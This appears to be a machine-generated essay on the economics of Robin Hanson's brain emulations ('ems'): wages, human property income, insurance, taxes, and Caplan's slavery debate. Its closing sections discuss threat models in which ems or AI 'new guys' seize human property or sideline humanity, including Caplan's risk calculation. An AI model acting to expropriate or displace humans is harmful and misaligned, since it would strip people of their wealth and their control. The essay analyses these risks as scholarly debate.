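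In Hanson's model, machine workers lower wages even though investors buy them as capital, because they do what workers do. One reply is that AI is a tool, so it counts as capital, and more capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. When power looms replaced weavers, cheaper goods increased demand and new industries created new jobs. Similarly, people could move up to managing teams of AI workers, and then to owning the businesses, though a copied manager could take the management jobs too.

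The economist Philip Trammell gives a more precise account of when full automation lowers wages. He compares robots to an increase in the human population. Under constant returns to scale, capital grows to match and wages need not change, as in the long-run immigration model. The effect on wages depends on how much capital it takes to make a robot, compared with the equipment that workers use. Wages rise if robots are expensive, because the extra wealth goes mostly into equipment, and fall if robots are cheap. This fits Hanson's result, in which wages fall because computers keep getting cheaper relative to everything else, and shows how much that result depends on ems being cheap.

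Trammell also notes that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity can produce something valuable, its price may rise until a robot that runs on it is no longer so cheap. This corrects a common version of the argument, in which nobody will hire a human if a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour. For ems, a wage near the cost of hardware is therefore low only if the hardware and the energy to run it remain cheap. Factories can keep making computers, but land and energy are harder to expand. A shortage of either could raise the cost of running an em and make every worker less productive, which is Barnett's long-run case. Trammell considers this effect weak at present because only a small share of output goes to natural resources, but he limits that judgment to economies not too far from today's, and an economy with thousands of ems for every human would be very far from today's.

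Humans might also lose access to the tools that make them productive. If a machine worker can get more out of every truck or workshop than a human can, it can outbid the human for them while they are scarce, leaving the human to earn only what is possible without tools. Trammell shows how this could happen even under constant returns, using an example in which capital can produce goods either alone or with human labor. As the first method improves, investors move capital out of the second, and wages fall toward zero. Wages rise instead if the tools that people use improve just as fast.

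Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) examines whether goods that have to come from a human, such as live concerts, could keep labor's share of total income high. In principle, even a mild taste for them is enough. Once people have plenty of everything machines make, doubling it again is worth less to them than one more concert, and eventually they spend nearly all their income on human performers. Forethought still expects labor's share to fall toward zero, because land and other scarce things will compete for the same money, concerts take up time that people could spend on something better, and machines will invent new goods that people want. Coca-Cola's original drink, for instance, fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept inventing alternatives.

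This weakens Hanson's exception, which assumes a fixed share for human-only services, but human wages could still rise while that share fell. In his example, output per human grows by about 30 percent a year, so human wages would fall only if the share shrank by more than about a quarter each year.

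## Whether humans could live on what they own

If ems push wages down to the cost of hardware, most humans will need another source of income. Hanson points out that humans own everything at the start, including the land, buildings, patents and company shares from which the em economy grows. A new em has nothing or is in debt. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans will become the retirees of the new world.

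After a conversation in which he and Hanson ended up agreeing almost completely, Caplan summarized the idea in *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The economist Julian Simon held that people tend to grow richer as their numbers grow. Humans and robots would earn the same subsistence wage, but humans would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have only their wages.

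### How fast property income would grow

In Hanson's growth model, output grows by 45 percent a year once machine workers can do every job. He notes that income per human could then rise rapidly if humans kept a constant fraction of capital. The 45 percent is an instantaneous rate, which means that growth compounds continuously. Over ten years, the income of a person with a fixed share of output would therefore grow by a factor of

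$$e^{0.45 \times 10} = e^{4.5} \approx 90.$$

Someone who started with $2,000 a year from shares and rent would end with about $180,000 a year, a 90-fold increase. (Compounding once a year would give about a 41-fold increase.) With the monthly doubling that Hanson assumes in the book, the 90-fold increase would take six and a half months.

To keep a fixed share of the economy, an owner has to reinvest most of the income. Suppose investments return 50 percent a year and the economy grows at 45 percent. The owner can then spend only about a tenth of the return. Someone who just wants to get by needs much less capital. At a 50 percent return, $40,000 covers living costs of $20,000 a year indefinitely, whereas at 5 percent it takes $400,000.

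This helps explain Hanson's remark in IEEE Spectrum that any small part of the owners' wealth should let humans live comfortably "somewhere". He expects astronomical rents to keep most humans out of the places where ems live, and $20,000 a year would buy little if land became that expensive everywhere. He also estimates in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the human share of income would slowly fall, so 90-fold is probably too high for the average human even if his growth rate is right.

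### Loans and ownership

Investors pay for a new em because they expect to recover the money from its wages, either through loan payments from a free em or directly as its owners. The contract lawyer from the earlier example costs $10,000 a year in loan payments and running costs and wants another $5,000 for herself. If she is free, a lender receives the loan payments and she keeps the $5,000. An owner could take the $5,000 as well, but rival owners would see the profit and make more lawyers until the wage fell to $10,000. In both cases investors earn the ordinary return on their money, and the wage ends up near the cost of hardware. This is presumably why Hanson thinks his economic conclusions depend little on whether ems are free, indebted or enslaved.

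Natives can gain from immigration by trading with immigrants or by owning capital that becomes scarcer, but apart from taxes they have no claim on immigrants' wages. Humans who financed ems would have a claim on the ems' wages from the first day.

Lenders would still depend on the law to collect. In 1994 Hanson suggested that they could refuse to lend to an upload if another copy in its family had defaulted on purpose, or could lend to the whole family jointly. If the law forbade such terms, investors would have less reason to finance free ems and more reason to own ems.

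### Caplan's docile slaves

Caplan (2016) expects humans to own ems outright. He argues that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves, because most people wouldn't see them as human and the law wouldn't protect them. Humans could choose docile brains to copy. Slave owners in the past often didn't know how much a slave could produce, so quotas enforced by punishment could easily backfire. An em's owner could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives to excel, then demand the same from every other copy under threat of pain. Caplan considers this a great outcome because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

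Ems of this kind would be more like livestock than immigrants. They couldn't quit or save, and humans would own all the wealth while the arrangement lasted.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had never ruled out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect it for most ems. He wrote that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labor, and that employers who want creativity or initiative mostly use other motives. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive, and doubted that torture would make them more productive. Caplan answered on Econlib that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not free to quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of execution.

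Hanson then summarized the economics of slavery in the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*. In settings such as mines, galleys and cotton fields, owners controlled slaves fully, using pain to enforce it. For complex jobs, they more often let slaves make decisions and keep some income, and some slaves paid their owners a fixed sum plus a percentage of their earnings. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, and slavery tends to hurt workers' motivation, so he concluded that "Debt should be good enough." In *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected their ems to be treated decently.

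The history in Hanson's review is shaky. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called it too quick and said some of its statements were wrong. One passage he quoted puts slaves at about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, but the 1860 census counted about a third of people in the slave states as enslaved.

Hanson still has the better argument about pain, because one weapons program is little evidence about ordinary skilled work. Owners would also struggle to supervise such fast workers. An em running at 1,000 times human speed lives through almost three years in a day. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, compared a human owner who checks once a day to someone who sends sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Caplan's argument about docility is stronger, because Hanson predicted in 1994 that investors would look for capable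 people with the most "extreme and pliable values".

### People who own little

A high average income does not help people who own nothing, and Hanson agrees that this is a serious problem. In an Overcoming Bias post about insurance, he writes that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, and that if machines took most jobs, these people might starve without charity or insurance.

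Hanson's oldest remedy is to diversify. In 1994 he advised readers to buy mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to trade a fraction of their future wages for other assets. Workers without savings may have no other way to start, and they would have to sell early, because investors who expected ems soon would pay very little for human wages.

Hanson has also long urged people to buy what he calls "robots took most jobs" insurance. A manager holds a diversified fund of shares, bonds and real estate, and splits each $100 of it into two certificates. The first becomes worth the whole $100 if a defined event happens by a certain date, and the second does if it doesn't. The event might be, for example, the share of people in the labor force falling from above 35 percent to below 10 percent within ten years. Workers buy the first certificate, and investors who think the event unlikely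 buy the second. The fund itself backs both, so payment doesn't depend on an insurance company surviving the upheaval.

Hanson puts the cost at about $300 a year for a worker who earns $30,000, if the risk is 1 percent a year. At those odds, $300 buys a claim on $30,000 of assets, which would replace one year's pay after the job was permanently lost. The worker could live on that only if the assets then paid something like the enormous returns Hanson predicts, so a cautious worker should buy several times as much. Workers would also need to buy before the danger was obvious, because the price rises with the risk. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he said the em revolution could happen within five years once it appeared. He has not yet persuaded anyone he knows who worries about AI to pursue the plan, and he thinks regulations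 may prevent the sale of such certificates to workers.

Taxes don't require workers to plan ahead. Hanson argued in 1994 that if voters forced politicians to act, the politicians would do better to tax uploads and copies than to forbid them, and to give the money to the people who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads. The rate could be low, because after ten years of 45 percent growth, a tax of 1 percent of output would raise about nine tenths of what the economy produced at the start.

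But a country without an em city might have little to tax, since Hanson expects ems to gather in a few very dense cities. In the insurance post, he warns that a plan to tax some local citizens to support others can fail badly for this kind of reason, and he recommends global assets instead. He also conceded in a footnote to the 1994 article that such a tax, counted per upload, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

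### Who would buy the output

In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), the software executive Martin Ford doubted that there would be any boom for humans to share. He argued that workers are also consumers, and that most consumer spending comes from wages. If wages collapsed, sales would too, and businesses would have no reason to invest in making more. He also thought Hanson's claim that capital income could make up for lost wages was circular. Investors would bid up shares only if they expected people to buy the products, but people could afford the products only if their shares had already gone up.

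Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that if less of the economy's income goes to labor, more of it must go to the owners of capital, who can spend it. Producers would make what the rich want instead of goods for a mass market. He added that the owners' income doesn't depend on share prices, because firms can be thought of as renting machines and buildings from them and paying rent equal to each one's marginal product.

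That answers the charge of circularity. Ems would also buy hardware and energy, and investors would buy the materials to make more ems, so human shoppers would not be the only customers. Ford's second objection was about the transition. In a rejoinder, he described people who fear for their jobs, hoard cash and stop paying their mortgages, while house prices fall and businesses fail. He asked how the financial system would survive, and pointed out that production had just fallen in a real disruption, the recession then under way. Hanson granted that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive.

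Ford is right about this danger. Hanson's reply is about who receives the income from what the economy produces, but a panic can reduce production itself for several years. The danger of a panic is a weaker objection to Hanson's long-run claim, because an economy in a slump still has its machines and can use them again when spending recovers. Their remedies are also more alike than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ford wanted a tax-funded supplementary income for most people, which resembles Hanson's 1994 advice to politicians.

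### Whether voters would allow it

People who expect to lose their wages might vote to keep ems out, as Finney predicted in 2000. Hanson replied that most people would gain if their assets were well diversified, but he acknowledges that most own little besides their earning power. Without insurance or transfers, many voters would have good reason to keep ems out.

Hanson also asked how hard other nations would try to stop one that grew rich from ems, and left the question open. Countries have restricted immigration for generations while others admitted more people, so competition between nations does not force them to open their borders. With ems, other nations would have much stronger reasons to copy the first nation to use them or to stop it. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 45 percent a year while the other grows at 4.3 percent (Hanson's figure for growth without machine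 workers), the first will be nearly 60 times as large after ten years.

Hanson argued in 1994 that a ban would only delay uploads, because some country would eventually develop them and others might copy them in secret. He thought a delay would also make the outcome less equal and the transition more sudden. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first few uploads could run very fast and make huge numbers of copies before anyone else could compete. He thought almost everyone could gain from uploads if politicians compensated the losers, but admitted political systems often fail to find such bargains.

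### Whether ems would leave human property alone

Today's workers do not kill retirees and take their savings. Hanson explains this partly by social ties and partly by self-interest, since doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Ems would not expect to become human, but they would expect to retire, and retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. He therefore thinks ems may be reluctant to rob humans if both groups depend on the same laws and banks and have many friends in common.

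He made a similar argument in 1994. Short people could murder all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they don't because they have tall friends and know that some other group might be next. He added that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves have often rebelled. He advised letting uploads live, work and borrow alongside everyone else, and warned that heavy special taxes, or treating uploads as property, might be especially unwise. So he believes legal status matters for peace, even if it matters little for wages. His warning about taxes also limits how far politicians could follow his advice to tax uploads for the benefit of humans.

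Caplan objects that ems live too fast for such protection to last. In one human year they would experience millennia, enough time for something like 100 generations. Suppose that each generation has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. The chance that at least one does so within the year is

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39,$$

or about 40 percent. The result depends on how long a generation lasts. At 1,000 times human speed, with generations of 25 years, a human year contains 40 of them and the risk is 18 percent. But even at 18 percent a year, the chance passes 60 percent within five years.

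Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He said that "a reasonable hope" was quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two of the em era. Caplan asked again whether the calculation was wrong, and if so why. In a later comment on Econlib, Hanson put the chance of extermination within a year at no more than 30 percent, which suggests that he did not think Caplan's figure absurd.

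A weakness of the calculation is that it treats every generation as a new and equally risky gamble. If the danger depends mainly on something that stays the same, such as how well the em legal system protects all owners, then each peaceful generation is evidence that the next will be peaceful too. Caplan expects the opposite. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that within a few generations ems would develop a separate identity and separate social networks, and would vastly outnumber humans, who would hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing. Nobody has evidence for the 0.5 percent figure, but Caplan is right that a risk that looks small to ems could be large for the humans living through it.

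Caplan expects humans to stay in charge because he thinks ems would be docile and robot-like. His calculation implies a danger to humans only if ems have ordinary human personalities, as Hanson thinks they would.

In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), Katja Grace makes a related argument about AI, in which the newcomers' values matter as much as their number. She separates two changes that AI would bring. One is a large supply of cheap mental work, which she says "seems actively great" on its own. The other is the arrival of "new guys", her term for agents with their own goals, whose values nobody understands well. She thinks the danger comes from the combination, because the new guys would probably control most of the new labor.

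Grace draws the comparison with immigration more directly in *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, which another blog reposted with credit on June 1, 2026. She describes advanced AI as the immigration of "the conservative nightmare", in which newcomers with doubtful values undercut local wages, gain influence and finally sideline the original population, including those who at first benefited from the cheap labor. She takes no position on whether this picture is fair to human immigrants, but thinks it fits AI, whose values could be far stranger than any foreigner's.

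Ems would at first be much less alien than the AI she describes. Each would begin with a human's memories, values and attachments, and might have living relatives. But lenders would favor unusual people from the start, and Hanson expects copying to make em values evolve very fast.
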